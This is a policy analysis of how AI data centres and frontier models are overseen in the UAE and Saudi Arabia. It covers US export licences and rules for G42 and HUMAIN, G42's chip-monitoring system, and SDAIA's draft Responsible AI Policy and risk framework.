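Microsoft and G42 have not released the text of their agreement. The fullest public account is in *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a Georgetown University study by a former leader of Microsoft's public policy work in the United States. A joint committee is meant to meet every quarter to review compliance. G42 must check its customers' identities and exclude Chinese entities. If it breaks the agreement, it can face financial penalties, and Microsoft can take a dispute to arbitration in London instead of relying on the UAE's courts.

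The agreement appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs inside G42's data centres. It does not seem to cover G42's projects with other suppliers, or even some that use Microsoft technology but that Microsoft does not operate. Later in 2024, the US government approved chips for a facility in the UAE where G42 owns the building and Microsoft controls the computers, and it added its own limits on access and use.

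This gives Microsoft real power over its partner but does little for a public regulator. No government is known to have a seat on the committee, and an Emirati official worried about a model could not start the arbitration. The reference to responsible AI might cover some testing of models, but nobody outside the two companies and the governments they consulted can check whether it does.

### Who runs the campus and Stargate UAE

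The UAE-US AI Campus is much larger than the Microsoft project. The two countries' presidents attended its unveiling in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. G42 was to build five gigawatts of capacity on a ten-square-mile site and operate it with American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

The campus falls under the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, a new framework between the two governments. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, the movement of chips to people not allowed to have them. The two governments also agreed to strengthen customer checks and reserve the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The announcement contains no commitment to test models or report safety incidents.

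Stargate UAE is the first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 (2025) says it is building for OpenAI. G42, which Sheikh Tahnoun controls, reportedly owns and pays for the project, and its subsidiary Khazna probably designs and builds the data halls. Chavez expects OpenAI and Oracle to run the AI systems. Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco the networking and security, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). The Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner. As of September 2026, the first 200 megawatts were still due to open by the end of the year.

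Those 200 megawatts would be enough for a frontier training run. Chavez estimates that they could power about 1,400 racks holding 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

Several companies share the work at Stargate UAE, so no single one could answer all of an inspector's questions. G42 would know how much power a hall uses and who enters it, while OpenAI would know what it is training and how the model performs in tests. The UAE has primary jurisdiction over the site, but as of October 2025 Stargate UAE had no equivalent of the Microsoft-G42 agreement.

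### From chip licences to a standing approval

The first large approvals under the new framework went only to American companies. In October 2025 the United States cleared chip exports to the UAE for firms such as Oracle but left out G42, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

A month later, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements, which it did not publish in full. Chavez had predicted that licences for both countries would ban Chinese technology and staff and require logs, audits and access for American inspectors, but the final terms may differ.

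Even this first allocation was large enough to matter for safety, because either company could use it to host a training run that California would regulate. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, a plausible rate for this generation, 35,000 chips could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 33 days.

On 10 July 2026 BIS changed its export licensing rules for the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets named recipients receive advanced chips without a licence. The table shows the main permissions for the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

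| Recipient | Permission | Limit on chips | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Licence, November 2025 | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | Not public |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Licence-free approval, July 2026 | None stated | 6 April 2027 |
| UAE government agencies, excluding state-owned companies | Licence-free approval, July 2026 | None stated | None stated |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Licence-free approval, July 2026 | None stated | None stated |
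| MGX | Still needs licences, which BIS intends to review favourably | Set case by case | Set case by case |
| HUMAIN | Licence, November 2025 | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | Not public |

Other companies in the UAE still need their own licence or approval, and Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) criticises press reports that made the change sound like a general exemption. The exemption does, however, cover the companies most likely to host or carry out frontier training in the country.

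The July rule does not require G42 to log how customers use its chips, submit to audits or test models. The conditions of the 2025 licence presumably still apply to chips that G42 bought under it. They may not apply to later purchases, unless G42 has privately assured Washington that they will. This makes the licensing system, which was already opaque to outsiders, harder to assess.

Washington keeps one regular opportunity to put pressure on G42. G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless they have become American companies or successfully reapplied, or BIS decides otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* interprets becoming American as moving their headquarters to the United States. That would be remarkable for a company the Commerce Department calls the UAE's "national AI champion". If G42 reapplies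 instead, the commerce secretary will have 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

G42 welcomed the July rule as recognition of years of work on compliance. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked it and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The favourable treatment of MGX drew particular attention because of the firm's dealings with the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

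Saudi Arabia has received no comparable exemption, and no newer licence for HUMAIN appears to be public. The company is still expanding. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that by August 2026 HUMAIN was serving customers with AI chips from AMD, an American rival of Nvidia.

In October, HUMAIN announced up to 84 megawatts of additional Nvidia capacity, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the expansion at about 27,000 chips. That would fit within the 2025 limit if HUMAIN had not already used much of it, but the company has not disclosed how much remains.

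### What G42 monitors, and who can check

G42 calls its compliance system for American chips the Regulated Technology Environment. In November 2025, the company announced that the system would govern its newly licensed chips and had been "approved" under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. The July 2026 rule approves G42 by name but does not mention the system.

In February 2026 G42 said that the environment combines locked facilities, staff screening, access controls and continuous logging, and separates regulated chips from other equipment. It also said that the environment follows principles from NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. Semafor reports that G42 bars Chinese nationals from working at its data centres and keeps the servers physically separate from cameras and cooling systems, so that hackers cannot reach the servers through them.

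In the February announcement, G42 also said it intended to build a further layer, the Assurance Compute Framework. The framework would continuously verify where each regulated chip is, who controls it and whether its use is authorised, and would use cryptography to track the chips' work. G42 gave no technical design or deadline. It hopes that other countries in Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, will copy the framework.

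The table separates what American rules and Chavez's study establish from what G42 says about its own system.

| Question | Established independently of G42 | G42's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who logs activity? | The detailed licence conditions are not public | G42 monitors and logs continuously |
| Who audits the logs? | BIS has legal authority to audit compliance | The system allows for audits, but G42 names no outside auditor |
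| Who may inspect the site? | BIS can check chips after delivery and keeps an export control officer in the UAE | G42 plans "structured engagement channels" with unnamed regulators |
| Who learns what customers are training? | No published duty to tell anyone | G42's monitoring might reveal very large training runs |

The last row matters most for frontier AI. According to Semafor, G42 can detect changes in computing activity that suggest a customer is building a model large enough to raise national security concerns. This is plausible because a data centre owner can recognise a very large training run from power use and network traffic without reading the customer's data.

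But such monitoring would show only the size of a run, not whether the resulting model could help someone make a weapon. It would also be less useful at Stargate UAE, where very large workloads would not look unusual because the site is meant for them. G42 has not said whom it would tell if it noticed a very large run.

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has praised the plan, saying it could be "unprecedented", according to circuit.news' *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens ‘Ironclad’ Partnership* (2026) reports that he and the UAE's investment minister, Mohamed Al Suwaidi, chaired the first meeting of the partnership's working group in April 2026, which discussed chip exports and G42's security system. Helberg's praise suggests that the US government likes the proposal, but only an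 outside audit could show that the system works.

### The November 2026 rule on Chinese customers

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could often rent one abroad. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap.

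Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if the centre will provide significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if it will serve these companies' foreign subsidiaries. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt.

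The threshold is low by frontier standards. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at a total processing performance of 12 million, a score that combines the speed of the chips with the precision of their arithmetic. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, would reach it. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, those chips would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so a Chinese developer limited to that much computing power could not train a frontier model in any useful time.

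The rule asks several things of a Gulf operator:

- It must find out who ultimately owns its customers, including through intermediaries.
- It must add up the computing power that it provides to the affected companies, counting data centres that work together over a network as one.
- It needs a licence if a permitted use later changes into one that crosses the threshold.
- If it was already serving such companies above the threshold, it must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk future restrictions.

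G42 has these duties despite its licence-free status. Under the July rule, approved companies must still comply with American restrictions on particular uses and users, and BIS placed the November rule among those restrictions. The UAE and Saudi Arabia also have reason to make companies comply, because BIS warns that it may impose import restrictions or new chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion, or downgrade their export status.

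The November rule may come closest to requiring data centre owners to understand their tenants' work, though its purpose is narrow. Operators must find out whether a customer is Chinese, but they do not have to ask an American customer what its model can do.

### What the American conditions cover

The published rules, the reported agreements and G42's description together set out measures with four main aims: to stop companies from moving chips to unauthorised owners, to stop Chinese companies from using the chips remotely, to keep intruders out of the buildings, and to protect the computers from hackers. Keeping out intruders and hackers also makes AI safer, because a thief who stole a dangerous model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards.

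None of the published conditions requires anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, report a safety incident or pause training after a bad result. An operator could host the training of a very dangerous model and still comply with American export rules, as long as every chip was in its approved location and every user was authorised.

Export controls could cover models as well as chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of some model weights. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the export category for weights.

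American law could still affect the model through its developer. California's SB 53 probably applies to OpenAI even when it rents chips abroad, but OpenAI would send its reports to a California office, which has no duty to share them with the UAE or Saudi governments.

BIS also has difficulty monitoring how companies use exported chips. Chavez notes that BIS can check a shipment after delivery but may rarely do so, given its limited staff and the volume of exports. The US government had no central body for monitoring what happens on American AI systems abroad. Even under the Commerce Department's strictest programme for approved foreign data centres, which no Gulf company had joined by October 2025, officials would not necessarily see how an operator divides its computing power or how its customers train their models.

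Chavez also warns of "drift", in which a data centre might add a few thousand chips, then more cooling, then another building, without any step being large enough to trigger a new review. The July rule makes this easier in the UAE, because G42 and the eight American companies can now expand without applying for each purchase.

### The Iranian strikes and a scattered campus

In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and a third in Bahrain. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

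The redesign that followed would mostly affect the later phases. Construction of the first gigawatt is expected to continue, with extra protection from air attack. The other four gigawatts would probably be spread across several sites. Officials are considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, missile interceptors and jamming equipment. They may put the most sensitive systems, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The country's main ranges are in the northern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah.

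Nobody appears to have explained publicly how inspectors would work at such sites. A single campus would be fairly easy to inspect, since a small team could count the racks and compare the total with delivery records. Several sites would need more people and visits, and the operator could move chips between them after an inspector left. A developer can also split one training run across linked data centres, so an inspector at one site might see only a modest part of a very large run.

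Secrecy would make this harder. A government that expects missile attacks has good reason to hide floor plans and power connections, and a data hall that holds military data will not be open to ordinary civilian inspectors. Sites in the northern emirates would also involve other rulers, who own the land there, and Abu Dhabi's AI council would have no obvious authority over them.

The war also creates new gaps in the records. After a strike, an operator may report that hundreds of chips burned, and an inspector would have to confirm that nobody had removed them first. Jamming could interfere with location checks that rely on satellite signals.

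Remote monitoring of the kind G42 proposes would therefore become more valuable, although inspectors would rely more on the company's own equipment and logs. Model testing would be easier to protect from these problems, because evaluators need secure access to a model, which a developer can give them in an office far from the chips.

### Do American controls replace local oversight?

Some arguments favour leaving most supervision to Washington. The United States has leverage that no Gulf regulator can match, because the companies want its chips, and it has already made G42 give up Chinese suppliers. Small countries often rely on foreign regulators for complex products such as aircraft and medicines. Chavez recommends a similar approach for host countries whose legal systems cannot support credible oversight. The United States would make access to chips depend on direct contractual control,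 monitoring while the systems run, and limited access to the most advanced capabilities.

This argument would be stronger if Washington were using its leverage for AI safety. The July 2026 rule attributes the UAE's better treatment to its help in the war with Iran, its export controls and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. It does not mention how Emirati companies would handle a dangerous model. BIS is mainly checking who has the chips, whereas a foreign aircraft regulator at least checks whether the aircraft is safe to fly.

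American supervision can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to the Gulf. G42 was left out in October 2025, received a limited licence in November, and gained licence-free approval in July 2026. An Emirati regulator that relied on the licence conditions could have lost much of its protection without any decision by its own government.

Conversely, American controls may discourage the Gulf states from creating their own. G42 has to satisfy officials in Washington, so its best compliance staff will concentrate on what those officials ask about. The UAE government can point to the "gold standard" security system when foreigners ask about oversight, even though that system addresses a different problem. American tenants, whom both countries are trying to attract, might also see a second set of rules as an unnecessary burden.

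There is little direct evidence that American export licences have discouraged the UAE and Saudi Arabia from passing their own AI safety laws. No Emirati or Saudi official is known to have rejected such a law because the licences made it unnecessary, and neither country was close to adopting one before the licences were introduced. Weak interest in frontier AI safety would explain the absence of local rules just as well.

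The American controls may have made local oversight cheaper. G42 says it already screens customers, keeps detailed logs and watches for unusually large workloads, which are among the most expensive measures a regulator would ask of a data centre owner. The UAE could require G42 to notify an Emirati office whenever it detects a very large training run, and then require the developer to submit its safety tests.

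Sovereignty could be a motive for doing so. According to Semafor, G42's work on secure data centres began partly as a response to a 2018 American law that lets US investigators demand data that American companies hold abroad. A government that objects to foreign access to its data may eventually object to knowing less than Washington does about the computers on its own territory.

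## The Saudi Data and AI Authority

Saudi Arabia's domestic regulators are left to deal with what AI models can do, because none of the published American conditions covers it. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) has the broadest mandate among them, and it already penalises companies for misusing personal data. In April 2026 it published a draft policy that would bar developers from releasing a high-risk AI system until SDAIA had accepted their safety tests. No federal body in the UAE has published a comparable proposal for AI in general.

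SDAIA also runs much of the government's data infrastructure and is responsible for spreading the use of AI. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both its board and the sovereign fund that owns HUMAIN, the company SDAIA would most need to supervise.

### A mandate from the king and the cabinet

King Salman founded SDAIA by royal order in August 2019. It reports to the prime minister. The crown prince has held that post since 2022 and also chairs its board, so SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, answers to him in both roles. The cabinet decides the legal status of related bodies. In August 2026 it approved the statute of an AI ethics research centre in Riyadh that works closely with SDAIA, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework* (2026).

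According to the law firm Gowling WLG, Cabinet Resolution 292 of December 2019 made the new SDAIA the main authority for all data and AI matters, including regulation, development, oversight and coordination between sectors. However, penalties ordinarily require a royal decree, which Saudi Arabia has issued for personal data but not for AI.

DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026), a review by an advisory firm, describes the three agencies that SDAIA oversees:

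- The National Data Management Office writes the rules on data.
- The National Information Center operates the national data infrastructure.
- The National Center for AI carries out research and helps to put AI into use.

SDAIA is as much a software operator as a regulator. It runs Tawakkalna, the app through which residents use many government services, and it developed ALLaM, an Arabic language model that HUMAIN has since taken over. It follows a national strategy whose 2030 targets include a place among the world's top 15 AI nations, about $20 billion of investment in data and AI, and 300 start-ups. None of the targets that DGA Group lists concerns safety.

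### Forty-eight decisions under the Saudi PDPL

The Saudi Personal Data Protection Law (Saudi PDPL) is the best evidence of how SDAIA behaves as a regulator. The king enacted it in 2021, and it came into force in September 2023 after amendments. Organisations then had another year to comply. According to Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence Law Saudi Arabia*, the law applies to any processing of personal data in the kingdom and to foreign organisations that process Saudi residents' data. A developer training a model in Riyadh on ordinary web text would almost certainly fall under it.

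SDAIA announced that its committees had issued 48 decisions in 2025 against organisations that broke the law. Alsubaie, in *Saudi Arabia's data protection authority steps up enforcement*, calls them the first substantive wave of rulings. Some organisations had collected more personal data than they needed or had no legal basis for using it, and others had weak security. A notable number had sent marketing messages without consent, which Alsubaie describes as widespread in retail, telecoms and financial services.

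The committees can investigate, review evidence, issue warnings and fines, and order a company to change its practices. Under Article 36 of the law, SDAIA's president appoints their members and must approve their decisions. The article also lets a company appeal to a court. Most violations carry a maximum fine of SAR 5 million (about $1.3 million), which can double for a repeat offence. A fine of that size would be minor for a company with a billion dollars' worth of chips, so an order to stop a practice would be the more serious threat.

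This is a far better record than that of the UAE's federal data office, and a company in Riyadh has to take SDAIA's letters seriously. But SDAIA does not appear to have named any of the 48 organisations, published its reasoning or said how much it fined them. The law lets a committee order the publication of a summary at the violator's expense, but there is no sign that any of these committees did. Abu Dhabi's financial free zone has published only one comparable penalty, but anyone can read that notice and judge whether the regulator was fair.

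The announcement gives no names, so outsiders cannot tell whether SDAIA acted against a company that matters to the leadership. Ministries were probably not among the 48. The Saudi PDPL applies to public bodies, but Article 36 provides for warnings and fines only against private persons and private legal entities, and leaves public bodies to discipline their own employees. State-owned companies are more likely to have been involved. The Public Investment Fund owns most of stc, the largest telecoms company, and Alsubaie says unsolicited marketing is common in sectors including telecoms. A decision against stc over text messages would be modest evidence of SDAIA's independence.

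In the summer of 2026, SDAIA consulted on licensing standards for private firms that would audit how organisations handle personal data, and on standards for the firms that would certify them. According to DGA Group, the certifiers would have to be established in the kingdom and meet capital and staffing requirements. If the scheme works, SDAIA could later license AI auditors in the same way and would not have to employ every specialist itself.

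### Which AI rules bind anyone

Saudi Arabia has no AI-specific law and has not announced a formal process for making one, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. SDAIA has issued guidance instead. Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Builds Regulatory Environment for Data, AI to Promote Responsible Use* counts ten documents on AI governance, including ethics principles and a guide to generative AI for government bodies. The table shows the most important documents and the latest known status of each.

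| Document | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi PDPL | Anyone processing personal data in the kingdom | Law, in force since September 2023 |
| AI Ethics Principles | Anyone developing or using AI | Guidance, 2022 |
| Responsible AI Policy | Government, companies, non-profits and individuals | Draft, published April 2026 |
| Data Monetization Policy | Government bodies that sell data products, and their buyers | Issued 19 June 2026 |
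| AI-First Policy | Mainly government bodies | Draft; consultation closed 28 July 2026 |
| National AI Risk Management Framework | Government and private organisations | Guidance, launched 14 July 2026 |

### The draft Responsible AI Policy, clause by clause

The draft covers all government bodies, companies, non-profit organisations and individuals that develop, use or publish AI applications or solutions in Saudi Arabia, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026). HUMAIN and an American company offering a chatbot in the kingdom would both have to comply. It is less clear that the policy would cover a data centre owner that only rents out chips, or a model that is still in training and not yet part of any application.

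Under the draft, SDAIA would sort AI systems into four risk levels: critical, high, limited, and minimal or negligible. Nobody could release a critical-risk system. Before releasing a high-risk system, a developer would have to send SDAIA safety reports and technical test results and receive its accreditation. In this respect the draft is stricter than the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which let a company release a model without official approval.

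Some AI applications would have to be registered, and SDAIA would publish the register with each system's risk level. Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026), a consultancy's summary, adds that SDAIA would award ethics labels based on the maturity of a company's compliance. These labels could help buyers choose between suppliers, but a company with excellent compliance paperwork can still have a dangerous model.

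Developers would have to watermark all AI outputs, track content, use varied data to reduce bias, and build in features that explain how the model reaches its results, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation* (2026). Watermarks are practical for images and video, but much harder to make reliable in a short text or a few lines of code. Nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model arrives at an answer. SDAIA would have to interpret the watermarking and explanation requirements loosely, or few leading models could comply.

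High-risk systems would need audits. According to Digital Policy Alert, each organisation would also appoint one or more "protection representatives" to monitor its systems, an evaluator to review them periodically, and an AI office to report to SDAIA. The organisation would have to document each system's whole life cycle. Those records could help an inspector, since they should show when a training run took place and what the developer knew at each stage.

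Everyone would have to keep an internal record of incidents and set up a way to report them. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary of the security clauses, government entities would also have to notify SDAIA immediately of a serious incident and shut the system down as far as necessary to limit the harm. California's reporting duty, by contrast, falls on private developers, whose incidents a frontier AI regulator would most need to hear about quickly.

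SDAIA would run a sandbox, a controlled environment in which companies could test and certify their systems. The authority's staff could use it to gain some experience with advanced models before having to rule on one.

SDAIA could order the suspension of critical- and high-risk systems and take "deterrent measures" against providers that did not comply. The published summaries do not specify the size of fines. Compliance would become mandatory in phases, starting with large companies and organisations in high-risk sectors, so HUMAIN would probably be in the first group.

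The government does not appear to have adopted the policy. Digital Policy Alert's record ends with the close of the consultation on 3 May 2026, although DGA Group says the consultation ran until June. The OECD's AI policy database entry from 8 September, *Responsible AI Policy* (2026), classifies the policy as binding but still "proposed or under development".

It is also unclear how binding the final text would be. According to the entry, supporting regulations, standards and compliance mechanisms are expected to make the policy more enforceable later. Adopting the policy might therefore be only the first step, as it was with the UAE PDPL. SDAIA is better placed to take the remaining steps because it already has staff and working committees. But unless a royal decree backs the policy, a company that received a suspension order could question SDAIA's power to issue it.

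### Would the draft catch a model for what it can do?

A frontier model can be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it. Suppose a developer in Riyadh finishes training a general-purpose model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in power station software. The developer has no customers yet and describes the model as a research assistant. A regulator that classifies systems by use would treat it as low-risk, while one that looks at capabilities would ask for test results before the developer shared the weights.

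The tiers in the Saudi draft resemble the use-based tiers in the EU's AI Act. The Act also sets separate duties for models trained with the most computing power, but the published summaries of the Saudi draft mention no computing-power threshold and no category for general-purpose models with dangerous capabilities.

SDAIA's public statements also suggest a focus on how AI is used. Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that Abdulrahman Habib, SDAIA's senior adviser on AI governance, warned in September 2026 that humans are more dangerous than AI because they build the technology and decide how to use it. He was arguing for governance, but his argument locates the danger in the user, which gives little reason to inspect a model that nobody is using.

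SDAIA could still cover such a model at its discretion, since it would decide which systems went on the register and at what level. Nothing in the summaries prevents it from listing a general-purpose model as high-risk or critical because of test results. But it would first have to learn about the model, and the developer would have little reason to report a research assistant as high-risk.

A bigger problem is timing, because the strongest powers in the draft concern release. A developer could train a model in Riyadh, then copy the weights to California and release it from there, or use the model only inside the company. SDAIA might have the power to suspend a high-risk system in those cases, but the duty to submit tests would not obviously apply. A requirement to notify SDAIA before any very large training run would close most of this gap and would be a short addition to the draft.

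### Scoring a risk with the national framework

The National AI Risk Management Framework sets out how SDAIA would like organisations to judge such dangers themselves. SDAIA launched it on 14 July 2026 as guidance for government and private bodies, according to Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026), although Gowling WLG dates its publication to April. The US government's International Trade Administration had encouraged American companies to comment on an earlier draft. The framework is not binding, and it sets no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models.

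Gowling WLG gives the most detailed account. The framework starts from Islamic values such as justice, human dignity and doing no harm, and sets out seven principles:

- integrity and fairness
- privacy and security
- humanity, which includes keeping people in control of choices
- social and environmental benefits
- reliability and safety
- transparency and explainability
- accountability and responsibility

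An organisation then works through five phases: describing the system, identifying the risks, scoring them, deciding what to do about each one, and continuing to monitor. The framework covers general-purpose models. The risks it lists include cyberattacks, loss of human control and systems doing things they were not meant to do, so it at least prompts developers to think about capabilities.

The organisation scores a risk by multiplying its likelihood over a year by its impact, each rated from 1 to 4. The likelihood ratings are "rare" (below 1%), "unlikely" (1% to 10%), "likely" (10% to 50%) and "near-certain" (50% or more). The impact ratings are low, medium, high and catastrophic. A score of 1 or 2 is a low risk, 3 to 6 medium, 8 to 12 high, and 16 catastrophic.

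A developer might fear that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The impact would be catastrophic, which scores 4. If the developer puts the chance of this happening within a year at 5%, the likelihood is "unlikely" and scores 2, so the risk scores 8 and counts as high. If the developer then restricts access to vetted customers and estimates that the chance has fallen to 0.5%, the likelihood score drops to 1 and the risk score to 4, which counts as medium. The table compares these results with other estimates and with a trivial problem in an office tool.

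| Risk | Chance in a year | Likelihood × impact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tool gets the date of a meeting wrong | Over 50% | 4 × 1 = 4 | Medium |
| Model helps to make a biological weapon | 0.5% | 1 × 4 = 4 | Medium |
| Same | 5% | 2 × 4 = 8 | High |
| Same | 40% | 3 × 4 = 12 | High |
| Same | 60% | 4 × 4 = 16 | Catastrophic |

The first two rows have the same score, although the dangers are very different. If the attack caused $1 billion in damage, a 0.5% chance would mean an expected loss of $5 million a year, while a wrong meeting date might cost a few hundred dollars. Multiplying ranks hides this difference because a catastrophe is scored as only four times worse than a nuisance. A risk also needs at least a 50% chance of happening to reach the top level.

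Gowling WLG describes an official example that supports the same conclusion. A government agency uses a language model to help draft memos and meeting summaries, on approved infrastructure, with no sensitive data and a person checking everything. All eight risks in the example are rated medium. The weapon risk in the second row of the table would also be rated medium.

Many companies and governments use similar grids, which work reasonably well for frequent, moderate problems such as biased decisions or data leaks. The framework lets developers decide never to accept a catastrophic impact, however unlikely, but doesn't require them to. Developers also estimate the likelihood themselves. If SDAIA later makes the framework binding, a separate test for catastrophic impacts would improve it more than any change to the grid's numbers.

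### Guidance first, law later

SDAIA has a reasonable case for starting with guidance. Saudi organisations differ widely in how well they understand AI, and the OECD's entry lists inconsistent definitions and patchy data among the obstacles to a common policy. Guidance gives companies time to build records and staff before they face penalties, and it lets SDAIA correct mistakes without asking the king for a new decree. Alghamdi said in September 2026 that the aim was for governance to keep pace with innovation, not to slow it down, Al-Eqtisadiah reported. He also warned of the risks of handing important decisions to AI systems without enough oversight.

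DGA Group expects binding rules to follow the non-binding ones eventually. Data protection developed that way. SDAIA's data office issued interim rules in 2020, the Saudi PDPL followed in 2021, and the first large group of decisions came in 2025. If AI regulation took the same five years from the 2022 ethics principles, SDAIA would be penalising AI developers in 2027. That is still possible only if the government adopts the Responsible AI Policy soon.

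However, developers can train several generations of frontier models in five years, and HUMAIN is adding computing power now. Guidance also works best on companies that want a good relationship with the government and have little to lose by following it. A developer that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run and does not like the test results has more to lose.

### Promoter, operator and regulator

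SDAIA both promotes and supervises AI, as the UAE's new AI and Data Authority does, but on a larger scale. SDAIA's draft AI-First Policy would make AI the default consideration for public services and operations. According to DGA Group, the draft also calls for human oversight, data protection and cybersecurity, but its main purpose is to get government bodies to use more AI. If a ministry's new system were unsafe, SDAIA would have to suspend a project it had encouraged.

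SDAIA's Data Monetization Policy creates a similar tension. It allows government bodies to earn money from products based on government data, though not to sell the raw data. The Saudi PDPL takes precedence over the policy, but SDAIA both enforces that law and wants the new market for these products to succeed.

SDAIA's work as an operator is the hardest to reconcile with oversight. If a system at the National Information Center failed badly, the Responsible AI Policy would require the centre to notify SDAIA, its parent body, which would then decide whether to suspend the system and whether to tell the public. DGA Group reports no plan to give this task to another body.

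Separating the three roles would have a drawback. SDAIA's staff run national databases and have built a language model, so they know how such systems fail, and a small independent office might struggle to hire them. The old Emirati data office was legally independent but never managed to do its job. SDAIA could reduce the conflict without giving up any of the roles by letting outside auditors inspect its systems and by publishing its decisions, naming the organisations involved.

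### SDAIA and the four tests

SDAIA has an advantage over most regulators in the region because it employs engineers who build and run large systems. It has not shown that any of them test models for dangerous capabilities. Under the draft policy, the developer would do the testing, but SDAIA's staff would still need to recognise when a test was too easy or the developer had left out a result.

SDAIA's legal authority currently covers only personal data. It could question a developer about its training data and order changes to how the developer handles it, but it could not demand the results of a biological weapons test or halt a training run because of them. Adopting the draft would give SDAIA power over releases, and perhaps over systems already in use. SDAIA also maintains that the developer and the organisation operating a system remain legally responsible for harm, according to Asharq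 Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Moving from Adopting AI Standards to Shaping Them* (2026). This principle gives officials no power to prevent an accident, though it helps settle liability afterwards.

SDAIA is a separate organisation from HUMAIN, but it is not independent of HUMAIN's owner, because the crown prince heads both boards. Alghamdi could take a worrying test result directly to him, but if the crown prince preferred to let the project continue, SDAIA would have nobody else to appeal to.

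The 48 decisions show that SDAIA is willing to act against ordinary companies over ordinary violations, and many national regulators did less in their first years. But the decisions don't show whether it would issue an order against HUMAIN that delayed a project the crown prince had announced himself.

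## Overlapping Saudi regulators and the draft Global AI Hub Law

SDAIA has the broadest mandate over AI in Saudi Arabia, but other agencies have stronger powers over the data centres and computers it runs on. The National Cybersecurity Authority (NCA) can inspect a data centre, copy its files and switch off a system before any hearing. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) regulates cloud providers. The Digital Government Authority sets rules for ministries' systems, and the central bank supervises technology risk at banks. None of these bodies has a published duty to check whether an AI model is dangerous.

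In April 2025 CST also proposed a law that would let foreign governments and companies run data centres in the kingdom largely under foreign law. If the government adopts it, some of the most advanced AI work in Saudi Arabia could fall outside most of these agencies' powers.

### CST and the companies that sell computing power

CST's main statute is the Communications and Information Technology Law of 2022. It requires service providers to protect their users' information, and a provider that breaks the law can have its licence suspended or be fined up to SAR 25 million (about $6.7 million), according to Saudi Gazette. CST's cloud rules, which date from 2018 and have been revised several times, require companies to register if they control data centres in the kingdom and use them for cloud services.

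Registration shows CST who runs a site, but not what customers are training there. It may also miss some sites. A company that rents chips to an AI developer is probably a cloud provider, but a developer that builds its own data hall and trains only its own models there is not selling a service, so CST would have a weaker claim to supervise it.

Electricity planners might know more about such a site than CST does. Greenberg Traurig's *Saudi Arabia's Data Centre Expansion* explains that Saudi energy planners increasingly consider large data centres alongside industry and other heavy users. But official statistics do not yet show data centres' consumption separately, so outsiders cannot use them to spot a new training site.

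### The NCA's inspectors

King Salman founded the NCA by royal order in 2017. Under its statute (National Cybersecurity Authority, 2017), the NCA reports to the king and has its own budget. The king appoints the chairman of its board. The other members are the heads of State Security and General Intelligence, senior officials from the interior and defence ministries, and the NCA's governor. SDAIA and CST have no seats on the board.

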